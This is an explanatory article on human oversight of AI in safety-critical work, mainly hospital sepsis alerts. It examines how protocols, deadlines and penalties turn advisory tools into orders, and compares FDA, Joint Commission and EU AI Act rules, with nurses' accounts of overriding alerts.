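# Human oversight of AI in safety-critical work: when staff are told to use their judgment and required to follow the machine

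## What does it mean for a person to oversee an AI system at work?

Human oversight of AI means that a person monitors an automated system and can correct, reject or stop what it does. Employers rely on it heavily in safety-critical work, where a mistake can harm or kill someone. Hospitals, insurers and airlines that use AI often describe its output as advice and say that a member of staff makes the decision. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems.

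A workplace's rules can push staff to follow advice that they are officially free to reject. Suppose a hospital buys software that estimates which patients are developing a dangerous infection. Hospital policy says that the software only advises and staff decide. But the hospital also has a protocol, a written set of required steps, under which an alert starts a one-hour timer for blood tests and antibiotics. After an alert, a nurse examines the patient and thinks that he is dehydrated and has no infection. Although the policy leaves the decision to her, she can follow the alert with one click, whereas to depart from it she has to find a supervisor, get permission and write an explanation while the timer runs.

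### Three arrangements

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop" because developers and regulators use it for almost any human involvement and it doesn't show who controls the outcome. They would rather ask, among other questions, whether the machine acts unless someone stops it or acts only when told to.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, build a taxonomy on that difference. In an approval arrangement, the process cannot produce a decision without the person's contribution, so they compare the person to a gate. In a watching arrangement, the system produces its decision by default and the person can prevent, change or override it, so they compare the person to a switch. The two can look almost identical on a screen. The hospital's software might draft an antibiotic order and wait for the nurse to sign, or it might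 send the order to the pharmacy unless she cancels within ten minutes. If she does nothing, the order goes through only in the second case. Older scales of automation list these arrangements as neighbouring levels, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between them.

Some systems act alone. A car's automatic emergency braking, for example, acts too fast for the driver to correct it. People can still set the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand or study the logs afterwards, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls being "over the loop". This lets them influence later decisions but not the one in progress. A single job may contain all three arrangements. The same driver may have to confirm each lane change and be free to overrule the route, but can do nothing about the emergency braking.

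A nurse who must approve an AI system's outputs before they are used does not necessarily oversee the system. For Baum and Laux, an overseer is someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared, and who is in a position to consciously monitor the system and step in when necessary, to substantially reduce its risks. Someone who clicks "approve" on every output without judging any of them is not an overseer, even if their approval is required.

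Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, draw a similar line between doing a task with an AI system and overseeing that task. In their example, a radiologist who reads head scans with the help of a tool that looks for bleeding is doing the task. A senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses is overseeing it, and so is a safety officer who monitors whether the tool's accuracy declines over time. One person can hold both roles, as when the first radiologist rejects a wrong output and reports the pattern to colleagues. Baum and Laux accept this double role but consider it a hazard, because the person who has to keep the process moving loses some of the detachment needed to doubt it. They would add an independent overseer higher up. This helps with patterns of error but does less for an individual patient, because the bedside nurse may be the only person who could catch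 the mistake in time.

A person can be present without providing real oversight, and this situation has several names. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) call it "fictional human oversight" in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, uses the older term "quasi-automation" in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Under EU data protection guidelines, a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it, as the Spanish data protection agency notes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. A plainer term is nominal review, in which a person formally approves an output but lacks the authority, information, time or incentive to change it. In meaningful review, the person can detect a wrong output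 and change the outcome, and has reason to do so.

### Errors and automation bias

An alert system can raise a false alarm (a false positive) by flagging a patient who does not have the infection, or miss a case (a false negative) by failing to flag a patient who does. The consequences of these errors differ from one field to another. In the EDPS's examples, a bank that wrongly flags a payment as fraud annoys a customer, while a missed breast cancer may kill the patient.

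In a hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, 20 have the infection. The software flags 100 patients and is right about 15 of them, so it raises 85 false alarms and misses 5 cases. Its positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are correct, is 15%. On a second ward, 200 of 1,000 patients have the infection. If the software catches the same fraction of the sick and wrongly flags the same fraction of the well, it flags about 219 patients and is right about 150. Its positive predictive value rises to 68% because the infection is more common there. To know how far to trust an alert, a nurse therefore needs the figure for her own ward, which the developer's brochure may not give.

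Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output, or to miss what it misses, despite evidence that it is wrong. Psychologists describe the output as a shortcut that takes the place of looking for information and thinking it through. The bias becomes more likely as the system gets better, as Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, because someone who works with a reliable machine has good reason to spend attention elsewhere. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit sets in. (How often reviewers fall into it is a question for the experiments.)

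Staff who see too many false alarms can develop the opposite habit of dismissing alerts by reflex, including correct ones. Clinicians call this alert fatigue. An override is a staff member's decision to go against the system's output, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites override rates above 90% for some medication alerts. An employer who sees that many overrides has a reason to make overriding harder.

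The nurse in the example has noticed that the alert is probably false, so automation bias does not describe her. If she gives the antibiotics anyway, it is because overriding the alert would cause her too much trouble, and training her to be more sceptical would not change her decision. In the hospital's records, her click looks the same as a click from a colleague who never examined the patient or from one who examined him and agreed with the alert.

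### Four conditions

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They identify four conditions and treat all of them as necessary.

One is the power to change the outcome, which they call causal power. A reviewer lacks this power if the stop button does not work or if nobody acts on what the reviewer enters. They call such choices "pseudo-options". A reviewer whose option is real but unattractive still has causal power.

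The overseer also needs epistemic access, which means knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would lead to. This knowledge can be incomplete as long as it is enough for the job.

The person must also be able to use the power and the information, which at work depends largely on time and skill. Sterz and colleagues define this condition more narrowly as self-control, meaning that the person can choose any of the available courses of action and carry it through. Someone exhausted or numbed by dull monitoring may be unable to do this. They count competence as a support for several conditions, and time pressure as a threat to information and power. The EDPS restates the list with "agency" in place of self-control. The boundaries between the conditions are loose, but under any of these versions, a nurse with full authority and a complete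 chart can use neither if she has only forty seconds, or if nobody has taught her what the software tends to get wrong.

Finally, the overseer needs the right motive, which Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. A reviewer who could catch an error but does not want to is no safeguard. Employers cannot give people good intentions, but they shape the job, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely.

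On this account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if they have power, information and self-control, and they are an effective overseer if they also have fitting intentions. An employer who takes away one of the first three therefore also weakens the case for blaming the reviewer. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" power and "fitting" intentions vague, because the requirements differ between a factory robot and a university admissions tool. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not settle how much is enough.

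### How advice becomes instruction

An employer can turn a recommendation into an order without writing that staff must obey it. Seven common methods do this, and each works on a particular condition.

Pre-filled orders are the mildest constraint on oversight. They include defaults, which are options the software has already selected, and order sets, which are ready-made bundles of orders for one diagnosis. The doctor can still untick the box, but has less motive to review the order because accepting it takes no effort and changing it takes some. The effect can be large. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a review, describes a hospital study in which a default raised orders for a blood test after transfusion from 7% of patients to 59.4%. When the researchers reversed the default, the figure fell to 7.5%. But doctors can and do reject defaults.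 *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examines software that recommended blood-pressure drugs for patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode more than half of its alerts and mostly gave sensible reasons, such as wanting to repeat the measurement. When they did place the pre-checked order, they signed it only about a third of the time.

Deadlines take away time, and they can also take away information. If the test that would settle the nurse's doubt needs ninety minutes and the protocol allows sixty, she has to act before she has the result. In the extreme case, deadlines also take away the power to override, as when the software allows only a split second to do it.

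When staff need permission to depart from a machine's advice, the power to decide belongs to someone else. Designers of health records distinguish a soft stop, a warning the user can dismiss, from a hard stop, which blocks the next step until the user responds. According to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, some hard stops lift only after a call to a pharmacist or specialist. That can be a good way to prevent a dangerous prescription. But if a hard stop blocks departures from the machine's advice, the nurse who has seen the patient must leave the decision to a supervisor who has not. If the supervisor always refuses, the nurse has only a pseudo-option. The EDPS reports something similar in Poland's employment offices, where advisers could formally overrule a system that sorted job seekers into categories, but some local managers discouraged or forbade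 it.

When staff must justify overrides in writing but not acceptances, they have an incentive to agree with the AI system. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that a duty to explain oneself can make people more attentive, but they also expect that people who must file a report after every override will sometimes let a wrong output stand. An employer could remove this incentive by also asking for a sentence of reasoning on each acceptance, though this would take staff more time.

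Compliance dashboards, which show managers how often each worker or unit follows the system, also affect workers' motivation, as do the productivity targets that Gaube and colleagues criticise for rewarding quick acceptance. However, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes override frequency among the measures an organisation might use to check that its oversight is working. Staff will behave differently depending on whether their manager treats a low override rate as a warning sign or as good performance, even if the dashboards are identical.

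When staff can be disciplined for overriding the system, an override is no longer just inconvenient but puts their jobs at risk. The EDPS observes that operators hold back for fear of the consequences, particularly if the system later turns out to have been right, and treats this as a loss of agency. By the test of Sterz and colleagues, the threat removes the operators' motive to override but not their power to do so. The second reading seems more useful because it points to the remedy, which is to remove the threat. A nurse who expects a warning letter for overriding the system will not be helped by a more prominent override button. The EDPS's checklist includes a formal right to halt the whole system "without risk of reprisal" when operators suspect a systemic fault.

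Understaffing can have the same effect as all these rules, even where no such rule exists. A nurse with too many patients can have the authority to override the system, the chart in front of her and the desire to do well, but lack the time to check. Exhaustion then makes her less attentive. The problem doesn't appear in the policy or the software, so someone who audits only the documents will miss it. The EDPS's checklist therefore includes limiting the workload for each shift and giving operators no other tasks while they are reviewing.

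## What do the rules require of the human reviewer?

Makers of medical software often say it supports a clinician's judgment and does not replace it. In the United States, they have a legal reason to say so. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. But the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 exempted some clinical decision support systems, programs that give health workers a prediction, classification or recommendation about a patient. To qualify, a program must offer its recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them. A company that advertised its product as a replacement for the doctor would probably lose the exemption.

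In effect, Congress let the professional's review replace the regulator's, so if the professional's review is only nominal, the patient may have neither safeguard. Software that advises patients or their carers directly is not exempt from the regulator's review.

The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have created a similar incentive. It left out systems in which a human played a role, and Wilson and colleagues think this encouraged developers to claim a "human in the loop" without explaining what the human did.

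### The four criteria

To escape the American device rules, software must meet all of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
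4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, the intent being that the professional does not rely mainly on them when deciding about an individual patient.

In 2022, the FDA issued guidance explaining how it reads these criteria. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA replaced the document on January 6, 2026, with the current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it reissued on January 29 with a minor correction. The FDA lists the guidance as final, but it isn't binding, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the statute.

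Lawyers disagree about how much changed. Gonzalez and Newberger, in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), think the changes are more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA made them without seeking public comment. The law firm Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), describes them as incremental.

The criteria on images, signals and medical information concern the data the software uses. Software that analyses a pattern is a device, and the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, as are hourly pulse and oxygen readings. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, and a routine blood pressure measurement at an appointment is generally not a pattern either.

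The criterion on recommendations bears more directly on the reviewer. The FDA reads it to mean that software may inform or influence a professional's decision but may not replace or direct their judgment. A ranked list of arthritis treatments meets the criterion, while a specific diagnosis or a treatment directive does not. The FDA also considers software that recommends a single option to fail the criterion, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets every other criterion. This policy, known as enforcement discretion, applies to a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics, for example.

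A reviewer who receives a list of options has to choose from it, but one who receives a single recommendation only has to agree. In several of its examples, the FDA addresses this by specifying that a professional should review, revise and finalise the output. It doesn't discuss employers who make revision difficult.

### Urgent alerts

The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the criterion on independent review, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for a recommendation. It also cites automation bias, which it expects to increase when clinicians have to act urgently.

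The 2022 guidance also counted urgency against software under the criterion on recommendations. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a webinar by two FDA officials, explained that the agency has dropped it there but still considers it under independent review. This does not free urgent alerts from regulation, because enforcement discretion covers only software that meets all the other criteria. The webinar paired examples of software that the FDA would leave alone with similar software that it would regulate:

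| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA regulates the software as a device | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Too urgent for independent review |
| Assigns patients with chronic low back pain to one care pathway | Recommends a pathway for acute back pain after an injury | Too urgent for independent review |
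| Estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near-real-time measurements, to guide immediate action | Too urgent for independent review |
| Recommends one antibiotic from the patient's symptoms and history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose an infection | Analyses a signal |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Also analyses the scan to produce the findings | Analyses an image |

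The FDA sets no limit in hours or days for what counts as time-critical. It treats software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical, but its example doesn't state what period the prediction covers.

The FDA regulates alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as medical devices, so the infection alert in the earlier hospital example would probably be one. The FDA does this because it assumes that someone responding to such an alert won't have time to review it independently, yet the hospital's policy relies on the nurse to do that. Device rules can subject the product to more scrutiny, including clearance or approval before sale, but they don't give the nurse more time to review an alert.

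### Intended use and actual use

For software that isn't used for urgent decisions, the FDA gives detailed recommendations on the information needed for independent review. Makers should state who the software is for and which patients it covers, list the data it needs, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. The output should include relevant facts about the individual patient and flag missing or corrupted data. The FDA expects an adequate explanation even if the software is complex or proprietary.

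In one of the FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Doctors have time to consider the suggestions, but the FDA still classes the software as a medical device because the doctors can't tell what information it took from the patient's record, which variables influenced the result most, or whether the training cases resembled their own patients.

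These recommendations deal thoroughly with one of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight, information, and partly with another, time. They do not ensure that the reviewer has the power to change the outcome or a motive to use it.

Suppose a hospital buys the program that recommends an antibiotic, and the maker supplies everything a doctor needs to review its recommendations. The software and its label stay the same, but the hospital then adopts a protocol requiring doctors to order the recommended drug within thirty minutes or phone a specialist for permission to choose another. A doctor who reviews a recommendation carefully and concludes that it's wrong has to make the call before she can order a different drug, and she may miss the deadline.

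The FDA's wording suggests that the software's legal status is the same too. The statutory test is whether the software is "intended for the purpose of enabling" independent review, and the hospital's protocol doesn't change what the maker intended. The FDA describes software that passes as software whose professional user "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines or studies behind the recommendation, which is an assumption about the intended user. The guidance doesn't require anyone to check whether doctors at a particular hospital have the time, and it doesn't address hospital protocols or discipline for staff who disagree with the software.

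When judging whether software allows independent review, the FDA also considers how automated the software is and the "time-critical nature" of the professional's decision. It assesses urgency for the tasks the software is intended for, and in its examples the urgency comes from the patient's condition, such as a stroke or low blood sugar, never from an employer's rule. A lawyer could still argue for a broader reading, in which a thirty-minute deadline makes a decision time-critical whoever set it. That argument would be stronger if the maker sold the software with the deadline built in, because the deadline would then be part of the product.

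The exemption depends on working conditions that the FDA does not check. One hospital may use a program as a reference while another requires staff to follow its recommendations. The FDA has a reasonable defence, since Congress gave it a test for sorting products and it can't read every hospital's protocols before deciding whether a program is a device.

### Guidance for American hospitals

The Joint Commission, an independent body that sets health care standards and accredits hospitals, is better placed to examine those conditions. In June 2025, it announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians, that aimed to spread good practice on AI to more than 80% of American health care organisations and programs (Joint Commission, 2025).

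The Joint Commission and CHAI published their joint guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, in September. It has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, safety event reporting, risk and bias assessment, and training. Under the guidance, hospitals should put someone with technical expertise in charge of AI, keep their governing boards informed, and teach staff how to use each tool and what its limits are.

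Under the advice on monitoring, hospitals should ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether they will validate it on a sample that represents the hospital's own patients. Once the tool is in use, hospitals should keep testing it, and do so more often if it informs or drives clinical decisions. These checks could directly help a reviewer such as the nurse by giving her the positive predictive value for her own ward.

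The Joint Commission and CHAI also warn that overreliance on AI could reduce the role of human judgment. But they do not recommend a procedure for overrides, a minimum time for review, or protection for staff who depart from a tool's advice. A hospital could adopt all seven of their elements and still keep the one-hour timer and the requirements for a supervisor's permission and a written explanation.

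The reporting scheme has a similar gap. Hospitals should report AI safety events confidentially to an independent organisation, which can share the lessons without naming the hospitals. The examples include unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and a major decline in performance after an update, which are all faults in the tool. If staff doubted an unsafe recommendation but followed it because of a protocol, the hospital could report the recommendation without ever examining the protocol.

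The guidance does not bind hospitals, as the National Law Review notes. In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a certification based on it, which is also voluntary, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). The certification applies to a hospital or health system, not to any AI product. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists its five areas as governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. The certification does at least cover the hospital's own conduct, which the FDA's test leaves out. None of the five areas is specifically about staff's freedom to override the AI, although that could fit under governance or monitoring.

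### What the EU requires of makers and employers

The EU's AI Act places duties on both the provider and the deployer of an AI system. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses it under its own authority, such as the hospital that employs the reviewer.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) describes how the EU AI Act divides oversight of high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority.

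On the nurse's ward, the provider would have to build a working way to reject an alert and stop the system. The hospital would have to choose someone who knows how the software fails and give that person the authority to act. If the hospital reserved overrides for supervisors, it might argue that the supervisors were its overseers and the nurse was only a user. That argument would be weak if the supervisors never saw the patients and approved whatever the software recommended. Still, the duty to assign an overseer does not by itself guarantee that the person at the bedside will have that authority.

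The FDA treats automation bias as a reason to keep urgent software within its device rules. The Act requires providers to design systems so that overseers can remain alert to it. Neither approach helps the nurse in the example much, since she already doubts the alert. The requirement that overseers have authority matters more to her.

The Act also goes further than Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older European rule that restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a person's involvement in the decision. They argue that Article 14 of the Act instead requires that the person be prepared and able to intervene effectively. By that standard, someone who watches closely and never intervenes may be overseeing the system well, if they would have stopped a bad output. The number of overrides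 alone therefore can't show whether oversight is effective.

In the *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR. A company may therefore be making decisions, in the court's view, even if it calls its output a score or a recommendation.

### The delay, and the meaning of "effective"

Hospitals and other deployers do not have to meet these high-risk duties yet, because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on July 27, 2026. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment decisions, credit and education, the duties now apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, they apply from August 2, 2028. The nurse's hospital has until that later date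 if her alert software is high-risk because it's a medical device.

The meaning of "effective" oversight is also unsettled. Wilson and colleagues find the requirement complex and not yet legally clear. The European Commission's draft guidelines for classifying high-risk systems, open for consultation until June 23, 2026, offer one indication. According to Bauer, the draft makes clear that adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't overturn its output in practice.

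This is closer to how workplaces operate than the FDA's question about what the maker intended. But the draft guidelines cover how to classify systems, and they don't specify how many errors an overseer must catch or how long a review should take. They also don't resolve the case of a nurse who can overturn an alert but will be reprimanded for doing so.

Enforcement would be hard even with a clear definition. A regulator can confirm that a hospital appointed an overseer and provided training, but Bauer considers these steps a poor proxy for the overseer's ability to catch errors, an ability that can't be seen in the output.

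Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, expects contracts to settle what the reviewer must do until late 2027, if anything does. In his model, a firm that sells AI-assisted work with human backup promises to pay the client if the work fails. The payment must be large enough to account for failures the client can't prove. If €100,000 is at stake and the client can prove only half of all failures, the firm must promise at least €200,000. This promise would be more expensive for a firm without real backup, so it gives clients evidence of backup that a training certificate doesn't. However, courts may refuse to enforce a payment above the actual loss, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted the preservation of human skill as a reason to enforce one. The arrangement also helps the client more than it helps the employee who has to carry out the review.

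### Penalties for a justified override

Suppose the nurse overrides the alert, later tests confirm that the patient was only dehydrated, and the hospital gives her a written warning for breaching its protocol.

The FDA's guidance would not help her, because it covers how software is classified and the warning doesn't affect whether the alert is a device. The Joint Commission and CHAI's guidance wouldn't help much either, because it doesn't prohibit such a warning and is voluntary for hospitals.

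She would have a better argument under the AI Act once the duties apply. If the hospital had assigned her to oversee the system, Article 26 would require it to give her sufficient authority. She could argue that her authority is insufficient if she can be punished for using it correctly. The hospital could reply that she clearly had the authority, since the software accepted her override, and that she was disciplined for ignoring a clinical protocol. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the warning weakens her motive to override but not her power. Her case therefore depends on whether "authority" means only the power to override or also the freedom to use it without reprisal. The requirement that oversight be effective favours the broader meaning, but the courts have not yet applied it because the duties have been postponed.

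The EDPS's checklist comes closer to express protection because it includes a right to halt a system without reprisal. But that right covers a suspected fault in the whole system, and the nurse rejected only one alert. She might be better protected under employment law, or under measures outside these three regimes, such as California's 2026 laws and the Right to Override Act.

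## How does a hospital alert become an order?

Sepsis begins with an infection, often in the lungs or urinary tract. The immune system overreacts, and the heart, kidneys and other organs start to fail. It kills about 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to UC San Diego's *Artificial intelligence has the potential to transform medical care*. One in five American adults with sepsis die or go into hospice care, according to *Hospital Sepsis Management and Practices*, a CDC survey of hospitals.

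The early signs of sepsis include fever, a fast pulse, low blood pressure and confusion, all of which have other causes. Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher, points out in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can be certain afterwards that a patient had sepsis, but often can't tell while it is developing.

They also can't wait to find out, because guidelines recommend antibiotics within one hour for septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low, and within three hours for sepsis without shock. Seymour and colleagues (2017), in *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis*, studied 49,331 patients in New York, where the state requires hospitals to follow sepsis protocols. They found that the odds of dying in hospital rose by about 4% for each hour that antibiotics were late,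 but found no such link for the time taken to finish the first large infusion of fluids. Both treatments are standard, but the evidence for giving them quickly is stronger for antibiotics.

### From a score to an order

Hospitals use software to detect sepsis sooner. One of the most common programs comes from Epic, which supplies electronic health records to more than half of American hospitals. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, explains the appeal of such software in Hagland's *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (2026). A patient's pulse might climb from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125 over six hours, and only the last reading would set off an ordinary alarm. A model can detect the trend and combine it with a borderline fever, a nurse's typed notes and an old wound infection that the patient forgot to mention.

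Several steps lead from the model's output to a needle in the patient's arm:

1. Every 15 minutes, the software gives the patient a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 30 does not mean a 30% chance of sepsis.
2. If the score passes a threshold that the hospital has chosen, an alert appears on the screen of a nurse, a doctor or both.
3. The hospital's protocol sets out what happens next. Usually, someone checks the patient's vital signs and draws blood for two tests. One measures lactate, which builds up when organs get too little oxygen, and the other is a culture, which shows whether bacteria grow from the blood.
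4. The patient gets antibiotics before the culture results arrive, because bacteria can take days to grow.
5. If blood pressure is low or lactate is very high, the patient also gets fluids through a vein. The standard amount is 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight, or about two litres for someone who weighs 70 kilograms.

The developer supplies the score, and the hospital decides nearly everything else, including who sees the alert and what that person must do. Nurses generally can't prescribe antibiotics, but doctors can approve a standing order in advance, which lets a nurse draw blood or start fluids as soon as a patient meets certain conditions. If one of those conditions is an alert, no doctor has to examine the patient before treatment begins.

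A protocol can also require much less of staff. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes two pediatric emergency departments where an alert interrupted the nurse's work and prompted staff to call a "sepsis huddle", a short meeting about the patient. The hospital required the meeting, but staff could still decide that the alert was wrong.

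Most American hospitals now have sepsis protocols. In the CDC's survey of 5,430 hospitals, 93% said they had a standard process to screen for sepsis in 2025, 87% had order sets for treating it, and 75% had a guideline or standard care pathway. These figures include hospitals that screen with a simple checklist instead of AI.

### SEP-1

American hospitals also have a financial reason to enforce these protocols. Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers people over 65, scores hospitals on a quality measure, SEP-1, which sets out a bundle of steps for treating severe sepsis and septic shock. Within three hours, staff should measure lactate, take blood cultures and start antibiotics, and patients with very low blood pressure or very high lactate should also get fluids. Within six hours, staff should repeat the lactate test if the first result was high. Patients in shock may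 also need drugs to raise their blood pressure and a documented reassessment.

Healio's *Q&A* (2023) explains that scoring is all or nothing, so a hospital gets no credit for a patient if staff miss one step.

When Medicare introduced SEP-1 in 2015, hospitals only had to report their results. Since 2018, anyone has been able to look up a hospital's compliance rate. Medicare then added the measure to its Value-Based Purchasing program, which withholds 2% of participating hospitals' base payments for inpatient care and redistributes the money according to their scores. The Quality Reporting Center's *Fiscal Year 2026 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program Quick Reference Guide* (2023) gives the terms for the first year. Payments between October 2025 and September 2026 depend partly on how hospitals treated sepsis in 2024. A hospital starts to earn achievement points at about 60% compliance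 and earns the maximum at about 84%.

SEP-1, the sepsis measure, is one of six in the safety category, which counts for a quarter of the total score. If the six count equally, SEP-1 determines about 4% of the score. The payment that depends directly on it is therefore a small part of a hospital's income, though managers may care as much about the public ranking.

SEP-1 doesn't require hospitals to use AI or to treat every patient the software flags, but a manager who looked only at the SEP-1 score would want staff to act on every alert. Medicare calculates the score from the records of patients diagnosed with sepsis, so a hospital loses credit for treating one of them late but not for giving antibiotics to a patient who was only dehydrated.

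Hospitals are also more likely to monitor their sepsis care than the tools that support it. In the CDC's survey, 79% of hospitals tracked how they managed sepsis, for instance by measuring how long patients waited for antibiotics. Only 42% assessed the use, usability and impact of their sepsis tools. Many hospitals can therefore tell a nurse that she was slow without knowing how often the alerts on her ward are wrong.

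Patient groups wanted the payment rule. The Sepsis Alliance, a charity, argued in *Patient Advocates Applaud SEP-1's Adoption into the CMS VBP Program* (2023) that SEP-1 keeps hospital leaders and clinicians alert to the possibility of sepsis. This is a real benefit because doctors often miss the disease. Brooks, a health journalist, reported that the American College of Emergency Physicians and other health care associations objected to the rule.

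It is less clear whether SEP-1 saves lives. A 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open* found no link between compliance and lower mortality once researchers accounted for how complex the patients' cases were, according to Becker's Clinical Quality & Infection Control. Patients whose treatment fell short of the bundle tended to be older, have more other illnesses and arrive without a fever. A hospital's low score may therefore partly reflect its patients rather than its care. SEP-1 combines antibiotics with several other steps and fails a hospital for missing any one of them, so the study doesn't show that prompt antibiotics are useless.

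Medicare still uses SEP-1, and the Quality Reporting Center's *SEP-1 Webinar* (2026) trained hospitals on a revised version in May. According to the American Hospital Association, Medicare has also adopted a measure of how many sepsis patients return to hospital, although it won't affect payments for another year. Because that measure tracks patient outcomes, a hospital gains nothing from it by completing a step that a patient didn't need.

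### Adam Hart's refusal

Adam Hart has been a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, for 14 years. He told his story in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*.

A few years ago, he was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. As he listened to the crew's report, a sepsis alert appeared in the hospital's electronic system. Following hospital protocol, the charge nurse, who was running the shift, told him to take the woman to a room at once, check her vital signs and start fluids.

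When Hart examined her, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Patients need dialysis when their kidneys are failing and can't get rid of extra fluid. He warned that the usual amount of fluid could be too much for her and might collect in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted on the fluid because of the alert, and Hart refused to give it.

A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. Hart believes this prevented a life-threatening complication.

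A hospital spokesperson said they couldn't comment on a specific case. The hospital regards AI as one of many tools that support, but do not replace, its care teams' expertise and judgment.

This account comes from Hart, and the hospital has neither confirmed nor denied it. Nobody can know how the fluids would have affected the patient. Some patients with failing kidneys need fluids for sepsis, in amounts that doctors adjust carefully. But Hart had a specific medical reason for objecting, and the physician chose a treatment that took account of it. In its statement, the hospital described its general view of AI but did not say what its protocol required after an alert.

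Hart met most of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. He knew something that the charge nurse had apparently not considered, he had time to notice it, and he was willing to argue, but he lacked the power to change the treatment. He could refuse to start the fluids himself, but the charge nurse could have asked someone else, and only a prescriber could order dopamine. The patient's treatment changed because a doctor happened to be within earshot. If no doctor had been nearby, Hart would have needed a reliable way to reach one quickly.

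Medicare's current rules don't require a hospital to give such a patient the full amount of fluid. Since January 2022, SEP-1 has accepted a smaller volume if the prescriber records a reason, as ICD10monitor's *Important Update* explains. The Quality Reporting Center (2024) lists kidney failure and concern about fluid overload among the acceptable reasons, and states in its answers to hospitals' questions that there is no minimum volume. If Hart's patient came under SEP-1 at all, a hospital could therefore have withheld most of the fluid and still met the measure.

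However, the reason has to come from a physician, an advanced practice nurse or a physician assistant, so a bedside nurse can't record the exception. A local protocol can also be stricter than the measure it serves, particularly if the hospital wrote it before 2022 or simplified it for quick use. Hart's account doesn't give the year, so the exception may not have existed yet. If it did, the charge nurse was enforcing a requirement that Medicare had already relaxed.

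### Melissa Beebe's blood test

Melissa Beebe is an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, California, and a union representative. She described her case to the *Wall Street Journal*, and *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarised it and the hospital's reply.

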